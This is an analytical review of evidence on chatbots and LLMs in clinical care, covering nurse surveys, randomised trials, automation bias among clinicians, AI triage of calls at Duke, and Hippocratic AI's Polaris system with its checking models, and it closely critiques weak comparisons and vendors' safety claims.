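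Most of the nurses had little or no experience with such chatbots in clinical work, so they were judging the idea of a chatbot. Some may have pictured a clumsy scripted bot and others a recent LLM. Using a real product for a few weeks could change their minds in either direction. Incredible Health found that 67% of nurses who regularly used AI expected it to help the workforce, compared with 35% of non-users. Using AI may have made some nurses more optimistic about it, but those who already liked the idea were also more likely to start using it.

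### Whether training would raise use

Surveys often find that nurses with better digital skills are more accepting of AI, so researchers often recommend training. Awad, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *The role of digital literacy and ethical awareness in nurses’ acceptance*, surveyed a convenience sample of 350 nurses (those who were available and willing) at one Egyptian hospital between March and December 2025. They asked about AI in general rather than chatbots.

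The acceptance scale has 16 items based on the technology acceptance model, with totals from 16 to 80. The average was 47.1, almost exactly neutral. Intention to use AI, a part of the scale that runs from 4 to 20, averaged 11.2, slightly below the midpoint. Digital literacy correlated with acceptance (r = 0.42). A nurse who scored 30 points higher on the literacy scale, which runs from 60 to 300, would score about 2 points higher on acceptance.

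Awad and colleagues proposed that literacy works partly through ethical awareness, meaning attention to matters such as safety, fairness and accountability. They estimated how strongly each factor predicted the next, in standard deviations:

- literacy to ethical awareness: 0.46
- ethical awareness to acceptance, with literacy held constant: 0.28
- literacy to acceptance, with ethical awareness held constant: 0.29

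Multiplying the first two gives the indirect path, 0.46 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13. Adding the direct path of 0.29 gives 0.42, the total association.

Awad and colleagues conclude from this that digital literacy "enhanced" acceptance, but their data can't show that. Each nurse answered only once, so the study couldn't track changes in skill or acceptance. Nurses who like AI may practise more and become more skilled, or a well-equipped ward may encourage both skill and enthusiasm. A model with the arrows reversed would fit the same three correlations equally well. At one point, they suggest the reverse order themselves, with acceptance leading to ethical awareness and then to literacy.

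In Carter's survey, untrained nurses who wanted AI training had 0.27 times the odds of more frequent clinical AI use compared with trained nurses. After Carter adjusted for support at work, job role and other differences, the ratio rose to 0.94, which was not distinguishable from no difference. For untrained nurses who did not want training, the adjusted ratio was still only 0.24. Interest therefore seems to explain much of the apparent effect of training on how often nurses use AI.

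The adjustment may remove part of training's real effect if training makes nurses feel better supported. Untrained nurses who wanted training still had lower odds than trained nurses of having used AI at work in the past year (odds ratio 0.62). Supervisor support was a more consistent predictor. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 42% higher odds of any use and about twice the odds of more frequent clinical use. But nurses who already use AI may be more likely to notice that their supervisor supports it.

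A hospital could test the effect of training directly by randomly choosing which wards receive it first, then comparing how often nurses on each ward use an approved chatbot. It would also need to check the quality of their work, since a good course might teach nurses when not to use one.

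## Controlled trials with patients and clinical staff

In a controlled trial, some people do a care task with a chatbot and comparable people do it without one, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the chatbot. The trial's usefulness depends on what the comparison group had instead and which results the researchers measured. In trials of health chatbots, the comparison group has often had very little help, and many of the results are opinions about the chatbot.

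### An animated discharge nurse

*Taking the Time to Care* (Bickmore, Pfeifer and Jack, 2009) described a "virtual nurse" that explained discharge instructions to patients at Boston Medical Center. It was a scripted chatbot, presented as an animated character with a synthetic voice. A longer discharge process led by human nurses had cut readmissions and emergency visits by 30% in a trial of 749 patients, but it took up to an extra hour of a nurse's time per patient, which gave the hospital a good reason to automate the task. An ordinary discharge conversation usually lasted less than eight minutes.

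A nurse entered the patient's medicines, appointments and diagnosis, and the system printed them in a booklet. Staff then wheeled a touch screen to the bed. A character on the screen, named Louise or Elizabeth, went through the booklet page by page, pointing at a displayed copy, while the patient replied by touching short phrases such as "OK" or "What?" Multiple-choice questions tested whether the patient had understood. After a wrong answer, the character explained where to find the information in the booklet, and after a second failure the system alerted a human nurse.

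Nineteen patients used the system just before going home, for an average of 40 minutes. Fourteen (74%) said they would rather get their instructions from the character than from a doctor or nurse, and three had no preference. The most common reason was time. One patient said, "Doctors are always in a hurry."

The study had no group that received an ordinary discharge, so the patients were comparing 40 unhurried minutes with the system to their memories of busy staff. They might have been just as pleased with a human nurse who had 40 minutes to spare. Only eight of the 19 patients had low health literacy (difficulty reading and following basic medical instructions), although the researchers had designed the system for such patients.

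In a randomised part of the study, some patients met a version of the character that made small talk and expressed empathy, while the others met a plainer one. Patients rated the information from the friendlier version as more useful. They also tended to feel that it cared about them more, but that difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

Bickmore and colleagues planned a trial of 750 patients to find out whether the character reduced readmissions, which was the purpose of the project. AHRQ's *Virtual Patient Advocate to Reduce Ambulatory Adverse Drug Events* (2011) describes a smaller trial, in which the team enrolled 47 patients at high risk of harm from their medicines and assigned 24 of them to check in with Louise by computer from home. Only four logged in. They used the system about eight times each and set off 31 alerts, more than half of them about possible side effects.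 None of the four returned to hospital, but they are too few to credit Louise with that.

Brian Jack, who led the project, blamed a lack of internet access at home, which would be less of an obstacle now. Another obstacle may have been that patients at home have to remember the chatbot and decide to open it, whereas patients waiting to leave the hospital have little else to do when someone wheels in a screen. A high rating at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that people will use the same tool after discharge.

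### Reception desks and referral reports

The first large trials of LLMs in this kind of work took place in busy Chinese hospitals. Yale Scientific describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, in which nurses at a Wuhan hospital who dealt with almost one case a minute used an LLM to help with outpatient reception. A team led by Erping Long had built the chatbot from 35,000 real conversations between patients and reception nurses. It handled triage, administrative questions and reassurance that didn't need a doctor or nurse. Patients were more satisfied when the nurses had the chatbot's help.

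Satisfaction is reasonable to measure at a reception desk, where rushed answers upset people, but it doesn't show whether triage was correct. A patient politely sent to the wrong clinic may leave satisfied and discover the mistake later.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. It then gave the specialist a report with the patient's history, one to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or receive usual care.

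Consultations averaged 4.41 minutes with usual care and 3.14 minutes after patients had used PreA alone, a reduction of 28.7%. Results were practically the same whether or not staff helped patients use it. Specialists' ratings of care coordination rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5, and patients' ratings of how easy it was to communicate rose from 3.44 to 3.99.

Much of the jump in the specialists' ratings is due to the weak comparison. Basu (2026) points out in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* that specialists in the usual-care group received only the patient's age and sex. Almost any written history would have been an improvement, including a paper form that the patient filled in while waiting. Specialists could also tell which patients had used PreA, and the patients knew too, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have raised both sets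 of ratings.

The reduction in consultation time is more reliable because it comes from hospital records. But PreA moved some of the work to patients, and the 76-second saving excludes the time they spent answering its questions. A shorter consultation is also not necessarily better when the usual length is under four and a half minutes. A hospital could use the saved time either to see more people or to let each patient ask another question. Doctors who took part saw about 15% more patients per shift than matched doctors who didn't, though doctors were not randomly assigned to take part.

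### Home-visit nurses who felt more confident

A trial published in November 2026 randomised 140 home-visit nurses and analysed 105. One group had a chat tool loaded with clinical guidelines, and the other had no outside resources. Nurses with the tool reported less effort and more confidence. The researchers did not measure whether the nurses' answers were accurate.

A chatbot that makes a nurse more confident can help when she is right but endanger the patient when she is wrong. Suppose a nurse visits a man a week after surgery and finds that one of his calves is swollen. If she is unsure what this means, she will probably call a doctor. If a chatbot has assured her that some swelling is normal, she may not, and a blood clot could go untreated. On a ward, a colleague might notice the leg later in the shift, but a home-visit nurse is often the only professional the patient sees that day,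 so her doubts are one of the few safeguards against such a mistake.

The nurses' reports of less effort are ambiguous in the same way. They may have found the correct guideline faster, or they may have stopped checking, and their questionnaire answers would be the same in either case.

The comparison also favoured the chatbot because the nurses without it had no resources and had to rely on memory, so they would feel less sure. Home-visit nurses can normally at least phone a colleague or check a saved guideline. The trial therefore can't separate the value of the chatbot from the value of the guidelines inside it. A third group with the same guidelines in an ordinary searchable document would have made this possible, and most employers are choosing between such a document and a chatbot.

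A quarter of the randomised nurses (35 of 140) are missing from the analysis. If nurses who found the tool frustrating were more likely to drop out, the remaining nurses would make it look better than it was, much as regular users do in surveys. The lack of accuracy scores is a bigger problem. The researchers could have measured accuracy by giving both groups cases with answers that experts had agreed on beforehand, and checking how often the nurses were wrong when they felt certain.

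### Doctors who sent the errors on

Biro and colleagues measured accuracy in a 2025 simulation with doctors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either false statements or harmful omissions. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

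On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Epocrates, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any editing. The remaining misses are perhaps more worrying, because the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A log that counts edited drafts as reviewed would record these misses as successes.

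The doctors still liked the drafts. In a survey, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload and 75% that they were safe to use. The trial of home-visit nurses could not rule out the same combination, where people feel that a task has become easier but their mistakes go unnoticed.

The simulation had only 20 doctors, who knew that no patient would read the replies and may have been less careful as a result. But 22% of the drafts had errors. If errors were much rarer in a real clinic, doctors would see long runs of good drafts and might check even less. The simulation also had no comparison group of doctors writing replies from scratch, who would make mistakes too. The result therefore measures how well doctors catch an AI's errors, not whether drafts make replies worse overall.

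Even so, it gives a sense of how much protection human review provides. Suppose 3% of a clinic's drafts contain a serious error. Of the 30 errors in 1,000 drafts, reviewers as attentive as these doctors would stop about 10 and send about 20. Review helps, but it is far from a complete safeguard.

More careful review uses up time that the drafts were supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of AI drafts in a patient portal, led by the computer scientist Sarah Preum. Errors and unnecessary details in the drafts gave doctors more editing to do. Doctors who check the drafts properly may therefore save little time, and large time savings may be a sign that drafts went unchecked.

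### Automation bias

The doctors in Biro's study showed automation bias, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, for instance by sending a draft that gives the wrong dose. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt, for instance by sending a draft that leaves out the advice to go to hospital. Omissions are probably harder to catch when reviewing text, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

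People failed to correct automated systems' errors before LLMs existed, and avoiding effort is only part of the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Both conditions apply to a doctor with a full inbox who finds the AI's drafts helpful.

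*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without advice. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't increase tenfold.) Clinicians therefore need to distrust the AI when it is wrong, because simply trusting it less overall would lose some of the benefit of correct advice.

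Having the system explain itself has so far done little to help clinicians spot faulty reasoning, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately biased AI recommendations. The recommendations made diagnosis less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

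Tao and colleagues looked for automation bias among the specialists who read PreA's reports. They trained a program to predict from a doctor's notes whether the patient had used PreA, and it did little better than chance. They call this "compelling evidence" that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's conclusions.

That claim is too strong. The check would detect doctors who copied PreA's text or whose notes changed in some consistent way, but it could easily miss a doctor who accepted one wrong diagnosis in thirty and wrote it up in the usual style. PreA's reports and the doctors' notes openly disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, which could mean that both were usually right or that the doctors followed PreA when it was wrong. Basu notes that many cases could not be compared because the doctor's notes were missing, and argues for recording directly when doctors adopted, changed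 or rejected the chatbot's diagnoses. Planting known errors, as Biro and colleagues did, would be a more sensitive test, but the test would have to stop before any real treatment.

### Why a model can do better alone than with its user

Randomised trials have not shown that a doctor with an LLM does better than either one alone, even though the doctor can discard the model's bad ideas. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored well. In a second trial, on treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's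 opinion before or after forming their own, but did not outperform the AI alone.

A little algebra shows why this is hard to avoid. Let *m* be the share of cases the model gets right. Let *a* be the share of those cases in which the user also ends up with the right answer, and *r* the share of the model's wrong cases in which the user gets the right answer anyway. Then:

accuracy of user and model together = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

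The user improves on the model only if the errors they correct outnumber the right answers they throw away:

(1 − *m*) × *r* > *m* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the user rejects 15% of its right answers. The user loses 13.5 percentage points of accuracy. Correcting the model's errors can add at most 10 points, so even a user who caught every error would do worse than the model. As models improve, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject by mistake, so people have to be more discerning to add anything.

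Automation bias keeps *r* low. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the other two columns, using this 30% error rate.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (*a*) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (*r*) | Correct overall |
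|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Anyone who had accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored lower than that, and the most experienced radiologists scored only slightly higher. They rejected some correct suggestions and accepted some incorrect ones. These numbers don't carry over to a chatbot, because reading mammograms is different from having a conversation, and a tool that was wrong 30% of the time would be unsuitable for clinical use. But the same two kinds of error are likely wherever a person has the final say.

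The formula treats *m* as fixed, but in a conversation it depends on what the user types. Researchers who test a model alone usually give it a complete written case, in which someone has already picked out the important facts. Users have to pick out those facts themselves. Even doctors, who are trained to do this, can leave out a detail or ask about the diagnosis they already suspect.

Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested the use of LLMs for judging one's own symptoms in a trial with members of the public. Patients may not know which symptoms matter. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who favoured one explanation and described their symptoms to fit it. A man who is sure that his chest pain is indigestion may mention last night's curry but not the ache in his arm. The model's answer can then be sensible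 given what he described but wrong for him. He also has to understand the reply and act on it, and advice such as "seek medical attention if symptoms persist" leaves him to decide how long to wait.

A model's score when it works alone also depends on what the researchers measure. UNSW (2025) describes a test of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese chatbot, in 384 consultations with simulated patients who had asthma or unstable angina. It reached the correct diagnosis in 77.3% of consultations and prescribed a correct medicine in 94.3%, better than human primary care providers in China. But it ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations and prescribed inappropriate medicines in 57.8%. A doctor who removed those tests and medicines would have improved the patient's care without raising the diagnosis score.

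This is one reason not to conclude from the doctors' trials that clinicians should leave the decision to the model. Another is that the trials used written or simulated cases, so nobody had to examine the patient or notice that the history made no sense. The results still undermine the assumption that adding a human automatically makes an AI system safer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is a randomised study of a tool that makes suggestions while the doctor is talking to the patient. It argues that the benefit may depend on how the advice fits into the doctor's reasoning as well as on the model, and it too found a sign of overreliance.

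Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled trials comparing clinicians with and without an LLM, and judged the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. On average, clinicians with an LLM did better on several measures of diagnosis, but the gain varied widely between models and types of case.

### Anxiety before surgery

Most trials so far have involved outpatients or invented cases. Two Chinese trials tested LLMs with patients awaiting surgery, and both found less anxiety.

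Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, randomised 60 patients awaiting a knee replacement in 2023, of whom 55 completed the study. In one group, the surgeon answered questions about the operation in the usual way, using the department's own materials. In the other, the surgeon shortened each question to 20 words or fewer, a member of the research team entered it into ChatGPT, and the surgeon checked the answer and explained it to the patient, who never used the chatbot alone.

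Both groups started with average anxiety scores of about 13.5 on a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 21. After the consent discussion, the average was 10.5 in the ChatGPT group and 12.8 in the other. Five days after surgery, the averages were 8.3 and 10.7. Patients in the ChatGPT group were also happier with their stay, but depression, pain and knee function did not differ significantly between the groups.

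It is hard to say how much of this came from ChatGPT. In the ChatGPT group, the surgeon listened to each question, restated it, waited for an answer and talked the patient through it, with extra staff present. This made the consultation more attentive, regardless of the quality of ChatGPT's answers. The patients also knew which group they were in, and the main results are their own ratings. In a fairer comparison, the surgeon would have taken the other group's questions just as slowly and looked up the answers in a good leaflet.

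The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports on a second, larger trial of 268 men in Shanghai with newly diagnosed prostate cancer who were waiting to have the prostate removed. An LLM wrote personal answers to questions from 138 of them, while the other 130 had standard communication. The men asked about 13 questions each. Afterwards, the median score on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire that also runs from 0 to 21, was 3.5 in the LLM group and 6.5 in the standard group. These medians fall in the usual ranges for minimal and mild anxiety, respectively.

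Doctors also benefited, rating their workload at 37 with AI and 54 without. Their conversations with patients took 10.8 minutes instead of 19.4 (the article prints "months", evidently by mistake), so extra time with the doctor is unlikely to explain why the patients were calmer. This is an advantage over the knee trial. The men in the AI group may still have benefited simply from having all their questions answered in writing, which a nurse could also do.

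The researchers assigned patients by room, so men who shared a room got the same kind of communication. This stops roommates from comparing different kinds of communication, but one very anxious man can unsettle the others in his room, so the 268 results are not fully independent. An analysis that ignores this will make the difference look more certain than it is. Still, a gap of three points is large enough that some of it would probably remain after this correction.

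An exploratory analysis suggested that the AI's answers could reduce anxiety even without a conversation with a doctor. The researchers now want to send doctors only the questions that are unsuitable for the AI and let it answer the rest. Doctors would then no longer check most answers, and lower anxiety doesn't show that those checks were unnecessary. Before his operation, a man would be just as reassured by a wrong answer about his risk of incontinence.

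### Loneliness in hospital

Long hospital stays can be lonely and nurses have little time to chat, so chatbots might help by keeping patients company. But no randomised trial published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether a chatbot makes hospital inpatients less lonely. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* found that researchers had studied AI and loneliness mainly in people's own homes, the community and residential care. Studies of patients moving from hospital to home looked at recovery and the coordination of care rather than loneliness.

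Results from those other settings are too uncertain to fill the gap. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three randomised trials with 95 people in the AI groups and 95 in the comparison groups. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, a substantial benefit if real. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm. Results also varied between the trials far more than chance would explain, and some of the agents were robots rather than on-screen chatbots.

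The scoping review describes some promising studies. Among 291 older adults living alone, those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. However, they were not assigned to use it often, and people whose mood is improving may well talk more in general, including to a speaker. In a 12-week study of 50 older adults with chronic pain, loneliness fell significantly in a group with an enhanced routine of talking to a voice assistant twice a day. The comparison group also used a voice assistant, so the study is better evidence about the routine than about having an assistant.

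The result could be different in hospital than for people living alone, because patients are surrounded by people and many stay only a few days. A chatbot might relieve boredom at night, or it might give busy staff and relatives a reason to visit the bedside less. To test this, a trial would need to count human visits as well as ask patients how lonely they felt.

### Harm, length of stay and other untested outcomes

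None of these trials has shown that a chatbot prevents harm, shortens a hospital stay or reduces readmissions, and none could have shown that it doesn't cause harm. The two surgical trials measured anxiety, satisfaction and, in the knee trial, pain and function, but did not report length of stay. The PreA trial did not assess adverse events, repeat visits or the accuracy of the final diagnosis. Biro and colleagues counted uncorrected errors, which can lead to harm, but used imaginary patients.

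The size of the trials is part of the reason. Suppose a chatbot doubled the rate of some serious harm from 5 to 10 in every 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual significance threshold. The PreA trial, one of the largest here, had about 700 in each group. The knee trial had 55 patients and would most likely have seen no such event in either group.

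Researchers can learn about safety with fewer patients by counting errors before they cause harm. Basu proposes that trials should record how often a chatbot omits an important finding, reports an unsupported one, or fixes the doctor's attention on the wrong diagnosis. These errors are much more common than injuries, so a few hundred consultations might be enough. Length of stay is even easier to measure because every hospital already records it. A trial could randomise whole wards to have the chatbot or not and compare lengths of stay. It would need many wards, because they differ in how quickly they discharge patients for reasons unrelated to the software.

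## Records from chatbots in routine hospital use

Hospitals have begun using chatbots without waiting for trials of their effects on harm or length of stay. Some now answer patients' calls with a voice agent, and others have given thousands of nurses an AI assistant inside the patient record. Most of the evidence on these tools comes from records kept by the hospital or the seller, such as the number of calls, where they were directed and the hours staff saved. These records cover more ordinary patients than most trials do, but the hospital or seller chooses what to count.

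### A call to Duke Cancer Institute

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina runs a phone line where nurses sort callers by how urgently they need care. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 3 December that Duke would extend Sage, an AI voice agent from Ellipsis Health, to all eight of its sites. In a pilot, Sage had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, from 75% to 26% according to *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026). Sage is projected to save 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year across the eight sites, or about three and a half full-time jobs.

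On each call, Sage collects details from the patient and filters out requests that aren't clinical, such as changing an appointment. Reimagine Care, a company with a similar service for cancer patients, divides a symptom call into five stages, which Caffrey (2026), in *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits*, lists as capture, understand, prioritise, act and document. Suppose a woman rings eleven days after chemotherapy because she feels shivery. On a line like Duke's, the stages would go roughly like this:

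1. Capture: the agent turns her speech into text and asks who she is and why she is calling.
2. Understand: it recognises "shivery" as a symptom and asks whether she has taken her temperature.
3. Prioritise: it compares her answers with rules for urgent symptoms.
4. Act: it puts her through to a triage nurse. If she had only wanted a new appointment, it would have sent her request to the scheduling staff.
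5. Document: it writes down her answers so that the nurse doesn't have to start again.

A chemotherapy patient could die if a chatbot misjudges how urgent her symptoms are. Chemotherapy can leave her with too few white blood cells to fight an infection, and the resulting neutropenic sepsis needs antibiotics immediately. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* describes false reassurance as a much worse error than an unnecessary hospital visit. An unnecessary visit takes time and money and causes worry, while false reassurance can let a treatable problem become dangerous. A public chatbot also has no record that a patient had a particular drug eleven days ago. A hospital's agent could have that information if the hospital connects it to her record.

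Services catch urgent symptoms mainly with fixed rules. At one health centre, human operators listen for key words such as chest pain or loss of vision and send those callers straight to a hotline, according to Cleveland Clinic's *answering the call one click nurse triage*. In Leicester, patients on cancer drugs reported symptoms daily to a digital service, which sorted them into green, amber and red using criteria based on those of the UK Oncology Nursing Society. Clinicians then reviewed the alerts in groups, counting several reports of the same problem within 48 hours as one episode (Mohamed Azhar, Ray and colleagues, 2026, *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review*). Ellipsis Health has announced that it is adding triage rules from another company, Clearstep, to Sage, but Duke's version may not use them.

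Rules like these work best when the caller names the symptom. If a man calls to move an appointment because he can't get out of bed, an agent that treats the call only as a scheduling request may never ask about a fever. The simplest safeguard is to ask every caller about fever and new symptoms, whatever their reason for calling.

### Urgent calls that the agent might miss

Yesil's account of the pilot gives no count of urgent calls that Sage sent to the wrong place. Readers can't detect these errors from the two main figures either. When Sage mistakes an urgent call for a routine one, fewer calls go to nurses and nurses save time, so both figures improve.

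At Duke, 750 of every 1,000 calls used to go directly to a triage nurse, and 260 do now. If the 490 calls that no longer do were all about appointments and paperwork, Duke has removed a lot of pointless work. But if one in a hundred of them was urgent, the agent diverts about five urgent calls of every 1,000 received. Some diverted calls may still reach a nurse later, and that delay may be harmless for a question about nausea tablets but not for a fever.

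Duke could estimate how many diverted calls were urgent by having nurses listen to a random sample. If they find no urgent calls among *n*, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Finding none in 300 calls could therefore rule out a rate above 1%, but ruling out one above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 calls. Duke could also check which callers went to an emergency department within two days, which would catch some patients whose calls had sounded harmless.

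The results would need to be compared with those of human triage, which also involves errors. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* notes that the share of appropriate decisions by telephone triage nurses varies widely. Before Cleveland Clinic reorganised its calls, some patients who needed prompt attention were waiting for a call back. Sage might miss a few urgent calls and still make the line safer overall, because nurses with fewer routine calls can answer urgent ones faster. Yesil suggests judging such agents by whether staff learn of critical symptoms sooner without an increase in errors.

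Duke Health's *Virtual agent feasibility in oncology patients* describes a planned randomised comparison of a phone agent with a human for a different task, explaining a home monitoring device to people with lung cancer. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Tundra Space listed enrolment as zero in late May 2026, the month the study was due to start and finish.

### One model that speaks and others that check it

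Hippocratic AI, an American company, sells AI nurse agents that phone patients after discharge, remind them about medicines and explain how to prepare for surgery. University Hospitals (2025), an American hospital group, announced that it would use them for "non-diagnostic" tasks. Patients may still mention symptoms during these calls; for example, a man who gets a reminder about his blood pressure tablets may say that his chest has hurt since breakfast.

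The company's system is called Polaris. Its first technical paper, *Polaris* (2024), describes how speech recognition turns the patient's words into text, a main LLM runs the conversation, and a speech program reads out the reply. Specialist models give the main LLM extra information about matters such as lab results. In *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), company researchers Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues argue that no single LLM is safe enough for this work, because long conversations strain its attention and make it more likely to leave things out.

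The 2026 paper describes more than thirty of these checking models, which the company calls supervisors. They cover overdoses, over-the-counter drugs unsuitable for a particular condition, the caller's identity, and whether to pass the call to a human. If a woman with kidney disease mentions taking ibuprofen for her back, a supervisor can flag the risk while the main model is still talking about her appointment. Some supervisors guide the conversation as it happens, while others make the system pause before a sensitive step. After the agent books an appointment, another check confirms in the scheduling system that the booking exists.

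*Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the newest version, Polaris 6 Ultra, has 30 supervisors and 142 monitors. It plans its next sentence while speaking the current one and starts to reply in about 0.28 seconds. The system logs these plans next to the transcript, so a hospital's medical director can see which risks it detected and which it left for later.

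Mukherjee and colleagues report these error rates for an earlier version, Polaris 4:

| Task | GPT-4o | Polaris main model alone | With the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab results and vital signs | 18.0% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Medications | 10.9% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| Passing the patient to a human | 15.0% | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| Recognising medical words in speech | 12.8% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Clarifying and recovering from unclear speech | 24.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |

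A simple calculation shows how checkers could have such a large effect. If the main model makes an error in a share *e* of cases, and two checkers catch shares *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> of those errors, then:

errors that get through = *e* × (1 − *c*<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − *c*<sub>2</sub>)

With *e* at 7.4% and two checkers that each catch 90% of errors, the result is 0.074%, almost exactly the reported figure for passing patients to a human. This multiplication is correct only if the checkers miss different errors. If a patient says "fifty units" of insulin and the speech recognition writes "fifteen", every model reads the same wrong number, and adding more checkers may not help. In the table, adding the other models left errors in recognising medical words at 7.3%. It helps more for the agent to repeat the dose and ask the patient to confirm it.

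The company says it has since improved its speech recognition, partly by giving the program access to the patient's record. In 2,778 real calls reviewed by clinicians, misheard medicines or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls (from about 33 errors to about 6). At the lower rate, a million calls would still include about 2,000 such errors.

### Hippocratic AI's safety claims

All the error rates above come from the company. The comparison model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so a hospital choosing a system now would need a comparison with current models. Reviewers would also have to examine tens of thousands of medication exchanges to establish an error rate as low as 0.01%.

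Mukherjee and colleagues also report a clinical safety score of 99.9% across more than 10 million real calls. If that score is the share of calls without a safety problem, about 10,000 calls had one. Hippocratic AI's *Safest Clinical Voice AI for Healthcare*, on the company's website, claims "zero" incidents of harm in more than 323 million patient interactions. Both claims could be true if none of the errors hurt anyone, but call logs are a poor way to detect harm. If a patient follows bad advice and goes to a different hospital a week later, the log won't show it unless someone connects the visit to the call.

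The 323 million interactions probably took place over a smaller number of phone calls. In the April 2026 paper, the company reported 115 million interactions and more than 10 million calls, so it may count several interactions in one call. Anyone comparing its harm record with that of human nurses would need to know the number of calls and how many involved a clinical question.

Hippocratic AI tests its agents with clinicians before release. *Polaris 5.0* reports more than 7,500 American clinicians and 725,000 test calls, with outcomes graded from correct advice through minor and severe harm to death. The scale is sensible because it separates trivial errors from dangerous ones. But clinicians are likely to describe symptoms more clearly than frightened patients would.

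No independent group appears to have published an evaluation of Polaris on live patient calls by early December 2026. Some hospitals have published results, but not all of them are independent of the company. Hippocratic AI lists a case study on its agent's calls about bowel cancer screening, written by the company's chief medical officer and a senior executive of WellSpan Health, a hospital group that uses the agent. WellSpan has also invested in the company, according to Sacra's *Hippocratic AI*. In July 2026, WellSpan agreed to develop more agents with the company for use in and out of hospital (Pennic, 2026, *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership*). WellSpan knows the product well, and its results may be accurate, but other hospitals should want confirmation from someone who doesn't gain financially if the product succeeds.

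### How an assistant finds an answer in a patient's record

Chatbots for staff mostly help them find information in a patient's record. The information a nurse needs is often already there, but it may be in any of several hundred notes, test results and drug charts. When a nurse asks, "Has he ever reacted to penicillin?", the chatbot must first identify the patient, usually from the record open on her screen. It then gathers text from that record, passes it to an LLM with her question, and displays the reply, ideally with links to the entries it used.

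An assistant can use retrieval to select passages for the LLM or give it the whole record. Retrieval is fast, but the LLM doesn't receive any passage that the search missed. For example, a search for penicillin might miss an old note that says "rash after amoxicillin", although amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. Giving the LLM the whole record avoids this problem but makes it easier for the model to miss one line among thousands. With either method, the nurse may read "no reaction recorded" when the reaction is in the record. Such an answer is harder to check than a wrong dose because there is no entry for her to open.

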